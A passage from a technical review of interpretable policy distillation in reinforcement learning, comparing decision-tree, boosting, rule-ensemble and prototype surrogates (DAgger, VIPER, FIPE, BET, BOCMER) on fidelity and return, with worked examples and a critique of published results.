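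TreeSHAP's results are exact, but they depend on how the method handles unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The path-dependent version averages over a tree's branches, weighting each by the number of training states that went down it. The interventional version fills in unknown features with values from a reference set of states.

Suppose a tree adds 0.2 to the score for "fire" if the lander is both falling fast and tilted, and nothing otherwise. It tests speed first. Half of the logged states are fast, and the lander is tilted in 80% of those but in only 20% of the slow ones. For a state that is fast and tilted, the two versions give:

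| Known features | Expected output, path-dependent | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Speed | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Tilt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Credit to speed** | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| **Credit to tilt** | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP gives speed three times as much credit as tilt, while the other version divides the credit equally. Testing tilt first would not change the tree's output for any state, but the path-dependent version would then give tilt the larger share. A report that includes TreeSHAP values should therefore state which version it used. Neither version's credits show that the two conditions matter only together, which is the tree's whole rule.

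A boosted model explained with TreeSHAP is not self-interpretable in the sense used here, because the explanation comes from the attributions rather than the model's own structure. The attributions also describe the surrogate rather than the teacher agent it imitates.

### Boosted models built for reading

An explainable boosting machine makes the second method unnecessary by restricting what each tree can use. Every small tree tests either one feature or one chosen pair, so the trees add up to

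$$F(s) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(s_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}(s_i, s_j)$$

One can plot each $f_i$ as a curve and each $f_{i,j}$ as a two-dimensional map. This extends the idea of grouping one-split trees by feature to include some pairs of features.

A hospital example that Brown and Petrik use to argue for readable models shows the benefit. Researchers predicting complications from pneumonia found that their decision trees recommended sending patients with asthma home. The hospital's policy was to put such patients straight into intensive care, which worked so well that asthma looked protective in the data. In an ordinary boosted model, the effect of asthma could be scattered over hundreds of trees. An explainable boosting machine would put asthma's main effect in one term, where a doctor could spot it.

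Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, tried this on a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a neural network for each of four gaits, using 205 hours of simulated practice per network, then fitted surrogates to ten minutes of data per gait. During data collection, the network and the surrogate took turns choosing actions, and the surrogate gradually chose more of them. The gaits were unstable without this turn-taking.

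The actions are continuous joint positions, so Acero and Li measured agreement by $R^2$, the share of variation in the teacher's commands that a surrogate predicts. Explainable boosting machines scored between 0.964 and 0.991, slightly above ordinary boosted trees on every gait, so restricting the trees to single features and pairs did not reduce agreement on this task. Both kinds of surrogate kept the robot moving for full episodes without the teacher's help, and the ordinary boosted policy for walking earned over 10% more reward than its teacher. Short mathematical formulas, the third kind of surrogate they tried, scored between 0.66 and 0.73 and failed after a couple of strides.

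The resulting plots can be specific. While the robot trots, one term for the front left hip is close to zero unless the hind right thigh's position and previous command have opposite signs. But an engineer would need a set of these plots for every joint and every gait. In the ordinary boosted policies, the most important input for a joint was usually a previous command, often to the same joint. The robot receives 50 commands a second, and consecutive ones are probably similar, so this explains little about why the leg moves.

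Acero and Li also found that the two kinds of boosted model ranked the inputs differently, although both predicted the teacher's commands very well. By contrast, Koirala and Fleming found that their two methods sometimes learned different policies but prioritized similar features. A feature ranking is therefore weak evidence about the teacher.

Rule ensembles keep the idea of adding up small pieces but replace the trees with if-then rules. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, estimate the value of each action as

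$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_{a,i}\, \phi_{a,i}(s)$$

where $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if the state meets all of a rule's conditions and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{a,i}$ is the rule's weight. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Most of their experiments use ten rules per action.

Yang and colleagues train the rules from reward, as Brown and Petrik tried to do with trees, but keep the number of rules fixed. At each update, the algorithm removes the rule with the smallest weight, recalculates the other weights, adds the most useful new rule and recalculates all the weights again. Friedman's method never adjusts earlier trees, which is partly why it needs so many. On mountain car, the rules scored −147.7, about the same as a DQN at −147.5. They did much worse on a taxi task with passengers to pick up and deliver, scoring −21.5 against 3.3 for the DQN and 10.6 for a plain table of Q-values.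 Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of rules. But more rules didn't always help on mountain car, where ten rules per action earned a better average reward than 5, 20 or 50, although 50 had the highest success rate.

Some of these rules are easy to understand. On mountain car, the largest weight subtracts 28.2 from the value of pushing right whenever the car is not moving right. This fits the known strategy of building up speed by pushing in the direction of travel.

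Even so, a single rule can mislead. In blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking with a hand of 20 or more. Another subtracts 0.538 from that value when the dealer shows a 9 or higher and the player has at most 20. A hand of 20 against a 9 triggers both. A strong dealer's card lowers the value of almost any choice, so the negative weight on sticking doesn't mean that the agent should take a card, although Yang and colleagues interpret it as a suggestion that taking one might be better. To find out what the agent does, a reader has to add up the rules for each action and compare the totals, which means checking at most 20 rules when each action has ten.

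## Why can a model that agrees with the agent still play badly?

In the eight-marine StarCraft II battles, Liu, Chen and Tan also tested a decision tree fitted with VIPER. It agreed with the teacher 76.5% of the time but won only 0.7% of its battles. Their support vector machine agreed about as often and won 78.8%. Win rates can differ this much at similar fidelity because fidelity measures only how often a policy disagrees with the teacher, while return depends on where they disagree and what happens next.

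### How one error leads to another

Suppose a surrogate matches its Lunar Lander teacher in 99% of states. In a 300-step episode, it will disagree with the teacher three times on average. If errors are independent, the chance of no disagreement is $0.99^{300}$, about 5%.

A single wrong action can have lasting effects. A lander that fails to fire its engine picks up speed, and may soon be lower and faster than the teacher ever was. The behaviour log has no examples of such states, a problem known as distribution shift. A tree still assigns them to a leaf, but that leaf's action comes from logged states that may have little in common with them. This makes another error more likely, which takes the lander even further from the log. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* (2025) makes the same point about imitation in general, noting that fitting to an expert's data only guarantees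 a match around the expert's own trajectories.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode length. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $C$ be the expected total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the surrogate's error rate on states the teacher visits. Then behaviour cloning guarantees only that

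$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The square appears because there are $T$ chances to make an error, and each error can spoil up to $T$ steps. With 99% fidelity and 300 steps, the bound on the extra loss is 900, which guarantees nothing because the loss in an episode can't exceed 300. The true loss can still be large. A surrogate that never recovers from its first error spends an average of 206 of the 300 steps off course.

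Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a less extreme example, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With a 1% error rate, the model makes three mistakes in 300 items if it always sees the correct previous item. If it uses its own previous output instead, their formula gives about 126 mistakes.

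Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a surrogate that errs in one state will often err in the next, very similar state. If errors came in runs of 30, with one run every ten episodes on average, fidelity would still be 99%. About nine in ten episodes would then contain no disagreement, but the rest might end in a crash.

### DAgger: training on the surrogate's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works like this:

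1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Let the surrogate act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would choose there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new surrogate to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that performs best in validation.

If the first lander surrogate falls too fast, the second round adds fast-falling states labelled with the teacher's response, such as firing the main engine, so the next surrogate can learn to recover. In early rounds, the teacher can take some of the actions, because a poor surrogate may reach states that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues report, however, that letting the surrogate take every action after the first round often works best.

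DAgger's guarantee, for a suitable loss and enough rounds, is

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any one surrogate of the chosen kind could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can usually recover within a few steps, $u$ is small, and doubling the episode length doubles the main term of the bound, whereas under behaviour cloning it would quadruple. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

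The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and use the same procedure with trees as a heuristic. DAgger also needs continued access to the teacher, because a fixed log doesn't show what the teacher would do in states it never visited.

More data doesn't help if the model can't learn from it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies game simulators that language models write as code. The language model failed to infer a rare rule even when DAgger supplied examples of it, so the paper concludes that distribution shift was not the bottleneck.

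A tree can also play badly because it is too small. Ringer and Tokic limited their trees to 1,024 leaves and suspect this is why their HalfCheetah tree reached only 56% of its teacher's return. Bastani and colleagues' HalfCheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and reached 96%. The teachers and training methods also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### VIPER: giving critical states more weight

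DAgger treats all disagreements alike. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues built on DAgger, uses the teacher's Q-values to give each state a weight:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the value of the state if the teacher acts, so $w(s)$ is the value lost by taking the worst possible action once. The weight is large in critical states, where a wrong action loses much of the remaining reward. If firing the main engine is worth 150 and every other action 40, the weight is 110, but if the values are 101 and 100, it is 1.

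VIPER adds a resampling step to DAgger. Before each fit, it draws a new training set from the collected pairs, choosing each pair with probability proportional to its weight. The first lander state is 110 times as likely to be picked on each draw as the second. CART fits a tree to the new set, and after the last round VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

Some teachers provide a probability for each action but no Q-values. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$. The weight then measures how strongly the teacher prefers its choice, which may not match how much the choice matters.

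The theory behind VIPER uses the exact cost of an action, $V(s) - Q(s, \hat\pi(s))$. Added up over the states that the surrogate reaches, these costs equal the return it loses compared with the teacher. The bound becomes

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi) + T\,\epsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ now weights each error by the state's importance. The factor $u$ has gone from the formula, but expensive errors are still expensive, since they make $\epsilon_N$ larger. The gain is that a surrogate can make many trivial errors without weakening the guarantee, as long as it is accurate in critical states. This proof also assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't strictly cover VIPER's trees.

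### A policy with 99% agreement and no reward

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up task. An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor with positions from −99 to 99, and it has 300 steps. There is a prize of 300 just below position −98 and a prize of 299.5 at position 99. The teacher walks left to −98 and then goes down. Only two surrogates are available, one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

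| Surrogate | Agreement with the teacher over its own 100 decisions | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 99 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 299.5 |

The left-going surrogate makes one error, walking past the turning at −98, and gets nothing. The right-going surrogate disagrees with the teacher at every position except 99, where only one move is possible. Everywhere else, the teacher would turn around and head for the slightly larger prize. A method that minimises disagreements would choose the left-going surrogate, whereas one that minimises the exact reward lost would choose the right-going one, whose errors lose only 0.5 in total.

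However, VIPER's sampling weights would not solve the problem in this example. A position's weight depends on the worst action available there, even if the surrogate would never take it. At every position from −98 to 98, some action leads to a return of zero, usually trying to go down where there is no way down. These positions therefore all have a weight of 300, and resampling leaves their relative importance unchanged.

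### Results for VIPER in Pong and StarCraft II

VIPER worked well in the 2018 experiments. On a version of Atari Pong with seven numbers describing the state, Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* suggests that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's because VIPER prioritises critical states. DAgger also reached a perfect score, so for this game the prioritisation mainly reduced the tree's size. Smaller trees are faster to verify.

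VIPER lost its advantage in StarCraft II. On the eight-marine task, Liu, Chen and Tan's DAgger tree won 22.8% of battles and VIPER's tree won 0.7%, though their fidelity was almost the same. They argue that VIPER discards too many examples and keeps ones that tend to be similar, so its tree learns little about rare situations.

Teamwork may add to the difficulty. If each marine's action matches the teacher's 77% of the time and errors are independent, all eight match in only 12% of steps. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapted VIPER to teams by growing all the agents' trees together. When choosing splits, it drops examples in which too few of the trees would act correctly, because one agent's correct action may be of little use if the others act wrongly.

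### Charging each wrong action its own price

VIPER gives each state one weight, which applies to any wrong action the tree chooses there. Suppose firing the main engine is worth 101, doing nothing is worth 100, and firing either side engine is worth 40. The weight is 101 − 40 = 61, so training penalises doing nothing as much as firing a side engine, even though doing nothing is worth only 1 less than the best action.

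Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, use a separate cost for each action. Their method, Dpic, fits a tree $\hat\pi$ to minimise

$$\sum_{s \in D} \Big( -A(s, \hat\pi(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi(s)] \Big), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better or worse an action is than the teacher's usual behaviour. In the example, doing nothing has a penalty of $1 + \alpha$ and firing a side engine has a penalty of $61 + \alpha$. To grow the tree, Li and colleagues replace the action counts in the usual entropy formula with these penalties. Their method can use a fixed log, but the log has to include the teacher's values as well as its actions.

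The constant $\alpha$ is a charge for disagreeing with the teacher, and it turned out to be important even for return. On cart-pole, where the teacher scored 200, they tried trees with different node limits:

| Maximum nodes | Behaviour cloning | Dpic, advantage only | Dpic with the disagreement charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 |

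Using the advantage alone failed badly with small trees. Li and colleagues explain that the advantage doesn't account for the different states the tree reaches when its actions differ from the teacher's. A Q-value estimates the return if the teacher acts from the next step on, so an error that looks minor can be serious if a small tree has to act afterwards instead. Staying close to the teacher keeps the tree in states where the estimates are more reliable. The results with the penalty are somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and kept the one with the best return.

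They also object to DAgger's extra data when the aim is explanation, because the teacher would never reach some of the added states, yet those states affect the tree's structure. On Pong, with trees limited to size 80, Dpic earned about as much as VIPER while visiting states closer to the teacher's (a distance of 0.087, compared with 0.345 for VIPER). A version of VIPER trained only on the teacher's states was, by their account, equally faithful, but it scored −7.6 in a game where a perfect score is 21.

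The choice of objective also changed the explanation. In a commercial fighting game, Dpic's trees relied on which stage of a combination attack the character had reached, while behaviour-cloned trees relied more on basics such as distance to the opponent. Li and colleagues find the explanation from Dpic's trees more reasonable. That explanation may be better advice on how to win, but it doesn't show that the neural network relied on the same features.

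### The case for fidelity

VIPER is a main target of Liu, Chen and Tan's complaint that surrogates drift away from their teachers. VIPER does penalise disagreements, and a tree large enough to copy the teacher everywhere could avoid this drift. But a small tree will make some errors, and VIPER's weights favour errors that reduce performance least. Suppose a lander teacher always corrects small tilts early, although waiting would work equally well. VIPER would give those states little weight, so the tree might leave out a habit that an observer would notice immediately.

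Their remedy, Fidelity-Induced Policy Extraction or FIPE, scores a surrogate $\hat\pi$ by

$$R_t = U_t - \eta\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

where $U_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ and $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ are the probabilities that teacher and surrogate give to action $a$. If the teacher fires with probability 0.9 and the surrogate always fires, the penalty is $0.01\eta$. If the surrogate never fires, it is $0.81\eta$. A larger $\eta$ puts more emphasis on fidelity.

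A tree has no smooth parameters to adjust, so FIPE uses this score to choose between trees. In each round, FIPE collects data while the teacher and surrogate share control, then fits a new surrogate and keeps whichever of the new and old ones has the better score. It also keeps a ranked library of at most ten surrogates, tests them in small trials and drops the weakest.

With decision trees as the surrogates, the results were:

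| Method | Win rate, 3m | Fidelity, 3m | Win rate, 8m | Fidelity, 8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.228 | 0.767 |
| VIPER | 0.778 | 0.660 | 0.007 | 0.765 |
| FIPE | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.240 | 0.791 |

FIPE clearly improved both measures on the three-marine task. On the eight-marine task, its gains over DAgger were small, and a tree that won 24% of its battles was still a poor substitute for the teacher.

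These results only partly support Liu, Chen and Tan's diagnosis. VIPER had lower fidelity than DAgger on the three-marine task, as they would predict. But standard DAgger minimises disagreements and ignores reward, so a preference for reward can't explain why DAgger's fidelity was also far below FIPE's. FIPE changes both the score and the way it selects surrogates, and either change could explain the improvement.

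A more expressive model can sometimes improve both fidelity and reward. Saulières describes MoËT, which combines several trees and weights them with a gating function. It beat VIPER on both measures, but the combination is harder to read than a single tree.

### Surrogates that outperform their teachers

Two 2026 papers show how far return and fidelity can diverge. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid by switching connections. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 separately grown trees.

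| Policy | Agreement with the network's preferred action | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 4,530 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 5,584 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 5,581 |

The forest's fidelity was 15 percentage points lower than the tree's, but both earned almost the same reward, about 23% more than the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network was not fully trained and chose its actions partly at random, while the tree and forest always made the same choice in the same state. Running the network with only its preferred actions would show how much of the gain came from removing this randomness.

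The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree and forest relied mainly on how the grid was connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the importance scores behind this comparison need careful interpretation when features are correlated. Still, an engineer who read the tree would probably learn more about a good way to run this grid than about why the network acts as it does.

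*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) converts a neural network into an ordered list of logical rules, then edits the list. It keeps an edit only if the return increases, even if the rules then agree less with the network. The test task has two rooms, a key and a locked door, and is small enough to calculate every return exactly. The edited rules achieved the best possible return in all 15 runs, and they always beat networks that had received only limited training.

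The paper also gives an exact formula for what disagreements cost. For a teacher $\pi$ and a surrogate $\hat\pi$ that each always choose the same action in a given state,

$$G(\pi) - G(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s:\,\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi(s)} d_\pi(s)\, A^{\hat\pi}(s, \pi(s))$$

where $G$ is the expected discounted return and $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the teacher spends in state $s$. The advantage $A^{\hat\pi}(s, \pi(s))$ is how much the surrogate would gain by taking the teacher's action once and then continuing with its own policy. It is negative where the surrogate's choice is better, which is how a surrogate can overtake its teacher.

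The same reasoning explains the corridor example, which has no discounting. The right-going surrogate disagrees with the teacher at all 99 positions on the teacher's route, but 98 of these disagreements don't reduce its reward, because it can still turn around and collect the prize at 99. Only the last one, at −98, reduces it, by 0.5.

This formula is much more informative than a bound based only on the number of disagreements. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard worst-case bound multiplies the disagreement rate by 20,000 times the largest possible reward. On the key-and-door task, a bound that uses the actual advantages was typically about 13,700 times tighter. Calculating it exactly requires a complete model of the task, which researchers rarely have for larger tasks.

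### Choosing a target

Return is the right target for a surrogate that will replace the agent, and fidelity is the right target for one that will explain it. Milani, Zhang and colleagues measure return because they intend to deploy their trees instead of the networks.

By contrast, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a tree with DAgger to replicate an agent faithfully, then uses the tree to help explain the agent's behaviour.

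Even when the surrogate is used for explanation, overall fidelity can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose a test covers 1,000 states, 20 of them critical, and the surrogate makes ten errors, all in critical states. Its fidelity is 99% overall but only 50% in critical states. A researcher who has the teacher's Q-values can use them to identify the critical states and report both numbers. Without them, the researcher can run the surrogate as a rough check, since a return far above or below the teacher's means that some of the disagreements matter.

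## How did the four models do when tested side by side?

In January 2024, Liu and colleagues fitted ID3, CART, nearest-neighbour and gradient-boosted models to the same trained agents, then let each model play in the agent's place. They mainly wanted to test their own model, the Backbone Extract Tree (BET). They used the four classic models as baselines, along with DAgger, VIPER and BOCMER, which discards most of the behaviour log. Some of the results are hard to interpret without knowing how BET and BOCMER use stored examples.

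### How BET works

BET combines the branches of a tree with prototypes, which Liu and colleagues call Bones. The algorithm starts with the whole log at the top node and works like this:

1. Group the states at the node by the teacher's action.
2. Divide each group into $N$ clusters of similar states, and average each cluster to get one Bone.
3. Make one branch for each action.
4. Send each state down the branch whose Bones are closest to it on average.
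5. Repeat the process in each branch that still contains more than one action.

On Lunar Lander, the top node would have four branches, one per action. Some states where the teacher did nothing will be closer to the Bones for firing the main engine, so they go down the wrong branch. The next node calculates new Bones from the states that reach it and tries to separate the two actions again. The top of the tree therefore gives typical states for each action, and the lower nodes deal with exceptions.

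To choose an action for a new state $s$, BET converts the distance $d$ to each Bone into a similarity and adds up the similarities for each action:

$$\text{sim}(s, B) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(s,B)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad P(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_j \text{sim}(s, B_{i,j})\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\sum_j \text{sim}(s, B_{k,j})\right)}$$

Here $B_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th Bone for action $i$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. BET calculates this at each node on the way down the tree.

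This rule can disagree with the one in step 4. Suppose a state is 0.1 and 1.9 away from the two Bones for "fire", and 0.8 away from both Bones for "do nothing". "Do nothing" is closer on average (0.8 against 1.0), but with $\sigma = 0.5$ the similarities add up to 0.98 for "fire" and 0.56 for "do nothing". The same state could therefore go down one branch in training and another when BET plays, a possibility Liu and colleagues don't discuss.

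The probabilities are also more useful for ranking the actions, since they are not literal measures of confidence. The similarities for one action can add up to at most $N$, so with four actions and two Bones per action, the highest possible probability is $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or 71%.

A Bone is an average, so it may not match any state the teacher visited. If the left leg touches the ground in 30% of a cluster's states, the Bone has a left-leg contact of 0.3. Like ordinary nearest neighbours, BET depends on distances, so rescaling one feature can change its decisions.

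Liu and colleagues' proof that training always converges fails. It relies on the cost always falling and never being negative, but the cost is a sum of logarithms, which are negative for values below 1. Clustering algorithms of this kind usually converge in practice, but they don't necessarily find the best tree.

### States where the agent may go wrong

BET is meant to identify states where the agent is likely to make a mistake. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent rarely errs in regions where it always takes the same action, so they treat states far from the Bones as error-prone. In their test on artificial data, these states were mostly near the boundaries between actions.

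Liu and colleagues tried this on a StarCraft II task called 2s_vs_1sc, in which two mobile units called stalkers fight a stronger enemy called a spine crawler. To win, the stalkers have to take turns absorbing damage. The Bones suggested four habits: advancing, surrounding the enemy, attacking, and "hit and run", in which a badly damaged stalker retreats. BET rated the choice between attacking and retreating as the most error-prone. They also used the Bones to find small changes to a state that would make the agent switch from attacking to another action.

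However, they didn't measure whether the agent lost more reward in the states that BET marked. Near the boundary between two actions, both are often about equally good, so choosing the wrong one may reduce the reward very little. BET would also rate a region as safe if the agent made the same serious mistake every time it got there.

### How BOCMER shrinks the log

BOCMER is a nearest-neighbour model with a much smaller log. The group first described it as BCMER in *Keeping Minimal Experience to Achieve Efficient Interpretable Policy Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The BET paper cites a later journal article, *Effective Interpretable Policy Distillation via Critical Experience Point Identification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

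The 2022 paper starts from the observation that trained agents repeat themselves. On mountain car, for example, the logged states pile up along a narrow track, and most are surrounded by states with the same action. BOCMER keeps only the states near a boundary between actions. For each logged state $e$, it does the following:

1. Find the closest state with a different action, $e'$.
2. Check whether any other state with the same action as $e$ is closer to $e'$ than $e$ is.
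3. If there is one, discard $e$. Otherwise keep it.

Suppose an agent fires at speeds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and does nothing at 0.3 and 0.5. The method keeps only 0.5 and 0.6. A model that copies the nearest case still switches at 0.55 from doing nothing to firing, so its policy hasn't changed. With logs of 10,000 pairs from four tasks, Liu, Liu and colleagues kept 1.4% to 19.1% of the states.

They claim that the discarded states never affect a nearest-neighbour decision. That holds in this example, but it can fail with two or more features. Suppose the log contains three states, described by horizontal position and downward speed:

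| State | Position | Speed | Teacher's action | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | Fire | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | Fire | No, because A is closer to C |
| C | 0 | 0 | Do nothing | Yes |

Now the lander reaches position 0.9 with a speed of 0.12. In the full log, the closest case is B, so the model fires. Without B, the closest case is C (at a distance of 0.908, against 0.918 for A), so the model does nothing. BOCMER therefore approximates copying the nearest case in the full log.

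In the 2022 tests, the reduced model matched its teacher more closely than decision trees did on Predator-Prey, a chasing game, but not on cart-pole, mountain car or Flappy Bird. It also lost some reward on Flappy Bird.

### The returns

For the 2024 comparison, Liu and colleagues trained DQN teachers for Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. For the two StarCraft II tasks, 2s_vs_1sc and the three-marine battle 3m, the teachers were QMIX agents. The scores are averages over 200 episodes, with win rates in brackets:

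| Model | Predator-Prey | Flappy Bird | Lunar Lander | 3m | 2s_vs_1sc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −70.23 | 24.79 | 283.33 | 19.21 (94.2%) | 19.88 (95.3%) |
| ID3 | −72.81 | −5.00 | −353.77 | 17.42 (80.3%) | 18.76 (83.2%) |
| CART | −72.98 | −4.93 | −309.73 | 17.58 (80.9%) | 18.54 (80.4%) |
| Nearest neighbours | −70.89 | 14.09 | −190.79 | 17.37 (79.5%) | 18.57 (81.1%) |
| Gradient boosting | −71.08 | 7.98 | 223.30 | 17.51 (79.7%) | 18.60 (82.9%) |
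| DAgger | −70.07 | 18.09 | 25.56 | 17.36 (75.7%) | 18.42 (79.3%) |
| VIPER | −70.95 | 14.33 | −71.47 | 17.08 (77.2%) | 18.83 (83.9%) |
| BOCMER | −68.56 | 24.77 | 269.22 | 17.67 (81.5%) | 18.78 (83.2%) |
| BET | −70.30 | 24.46 | 282.63 | 18.50 (88.2%) | 19.72 (94.0%) |

BET came within one point of its teacher's return on every task and was the best surrogate on the last three. BOCMER beat BET on Predator-Prey and, narrowly, on Flappy Bird. Liu and colleagues suggest that simple tasks don't require a model of error-prone regions.

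None of the four classic models was best overall. Nearest neighbours did best of the four on Predator-Prey and Flappy Bird, boosting on Lunar Lander, CART on 3m and ID3 on 2s_vs_1sc. Boosting was the only one that never came last.

ID3 and CART scored almost the same on Predator-Prey and Flappy Bird, and were 0.6 percentage points apart on 3m. On Lunar Lander they were 44 points apart, but both failed badly. This is what one would expect if "ID3" was really CART with entropy as its splitting formula. The 2022 BCMER paper, which has the same first author, used two versions of a binary tree, one with entropy and one with Gini impurity. This explanation is still a guess, because the 2024 paper doesn't specify which software or version of ID3 it used.

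### Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird

The models differed most clearly on Lunar Lander. Boosting averaged 223 points, above the 200 needed to solve the task, while nearest neighbours and both trees scored far below zero. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, so even if the trees crashed every time, they lost more than 200 further points through fuel use, speed, tilt or drifting away from the pad.

One possible reason is that a tree has to use steps to approximate a diagonal boundary between actions. Garrido-Merchán proves that the number of grid cells along such a boundary grows in proportion to $(1/\epsilon)^{d-1}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $d$ the number of features. If a boundary depended on all six of the lander's continuous features, halving the error would take about 32 times as many cells. The rule lists in that paper, which also use thresholds on single features, fell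 short of the teacher's return on Lunar Lander.

Boosting can form a diagonal boundary with far fewer splits because it adds together small trees that each test one feature. With ten steps for each of six features, that takes about 60 splits, whereas the boundary would cross about 100,000 grid cells. This might explain boosting's success on Lunar Lander, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. It also doesn't explain why boosting earned less than a third of the teacher's return on Flappy Bird, where nearest neighbours earned more than half.

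A tree can land without copying every boundary exactly. Ringer and Tokic's tree averaged 233 points on Lunar Lander with at most 1,024 leaves, though it learned from a different teacher. CART's −310 is therefore not a limit for decision trees in general. Liu and colleagues' tree may have been too small, or a few early errors may have taken it into states missing from the log.

The score for nearest neighbours is even less representative of the method. BOCMER also copies nearby cases, yet it scored 460 points more on Lunar Lander and almost matched the teacher on Flappy Bird. Its designers claim that discarding states has no effect on its decisions. If so, a model that copied the single nearest case from the same full log would have done just as well, so the baseline must have differed in some other way. It may have taken a vote among several neighbours, used features on different scales or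 learned from a different log.

In Liu and colleagues' table, only BOCMER and BET came close to the teacher's average of 24.79 on Flappy Bird. CART averaged −4.93 and ID3 exactly −5.00, which suggests that with ID3 the bird crashed at the same early point in practically every game. These results contradict their statement that all the methods work well on Flappy Bird because the game is simple and has few inputs.

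### A near tie in StarCraft II

On 3m, the four classic models had win rates between 79.5% and 80.9%, about 13 to 15 points below the teacher. This 1.4-point range is too small to rank them. For two models that each win about 80% of 200 games, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.04$$

or four percentage points. The number of games is itself unclear, because a win rate over 200 games must be a multiple of 0.5%, and most of the published rates, such as 80.3%, are not. Perhaps Liu and colleagues averaged several runs. But even with 2,000 games per model, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

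On 2s_vs_1sc, ID3 ranked first and CART last, 2.8 points apart. That the two most similar methods landed at opposite ends also suggests that chance explains much of the ranking.

BET's lead is more convincing. If each model played 200 games, BET's 10.8-point lead over ID3 on 2s_vs_1sc is more than three standard errors, and its 7.3-point lead over CART on 3m is about two.

The surrogates look closer to the teacher on return than on win rate. On 3m, nearest neighbours earned 90% of the teacher's return but won 79.5% of battles, compared with the teacher's 94.2%. Agents in these tasks also get reward for defeating individual enemy units, so a surrogate can lose a battle and still earn part of the reward.

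Other evidence suggests that nearest neighbours can do much better on 3m. Four months before the BET paper, three of its co-authors, Liu, Chen and Tan, trained a nearest-neighbour surrogate with FIPE that won 94.4% of its battles, 15 points more than the BET paper's nearest-neighbour baseline and six more than BET itself. The two studies may have used different QMIX teachers, but their results for DAgger and for VIPER on this task differed by no more than two points, so the conditions were probably similar. The BET paper doesn't include FIPE among its baselines.

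### What the paper leaves out

Liu and colleagues describe the paper as an early version of one they submitted to the IJCAI 2024 conference. It omits many details that a reader would need in order to interpret the scores or repeat the experiment:

| Method | Missing details |
|---|---|
| ID3 and CART | Depth, number of leaves, pruning, and how ID3 handled continuous features |
| Nearest neighbours | $k$, distance measure and feature scaling |
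| Gradient boosting | Number and depth of trees, and learning rate |
| DAgger and VIPER | Type of surrogate they trained, and number of rounds |
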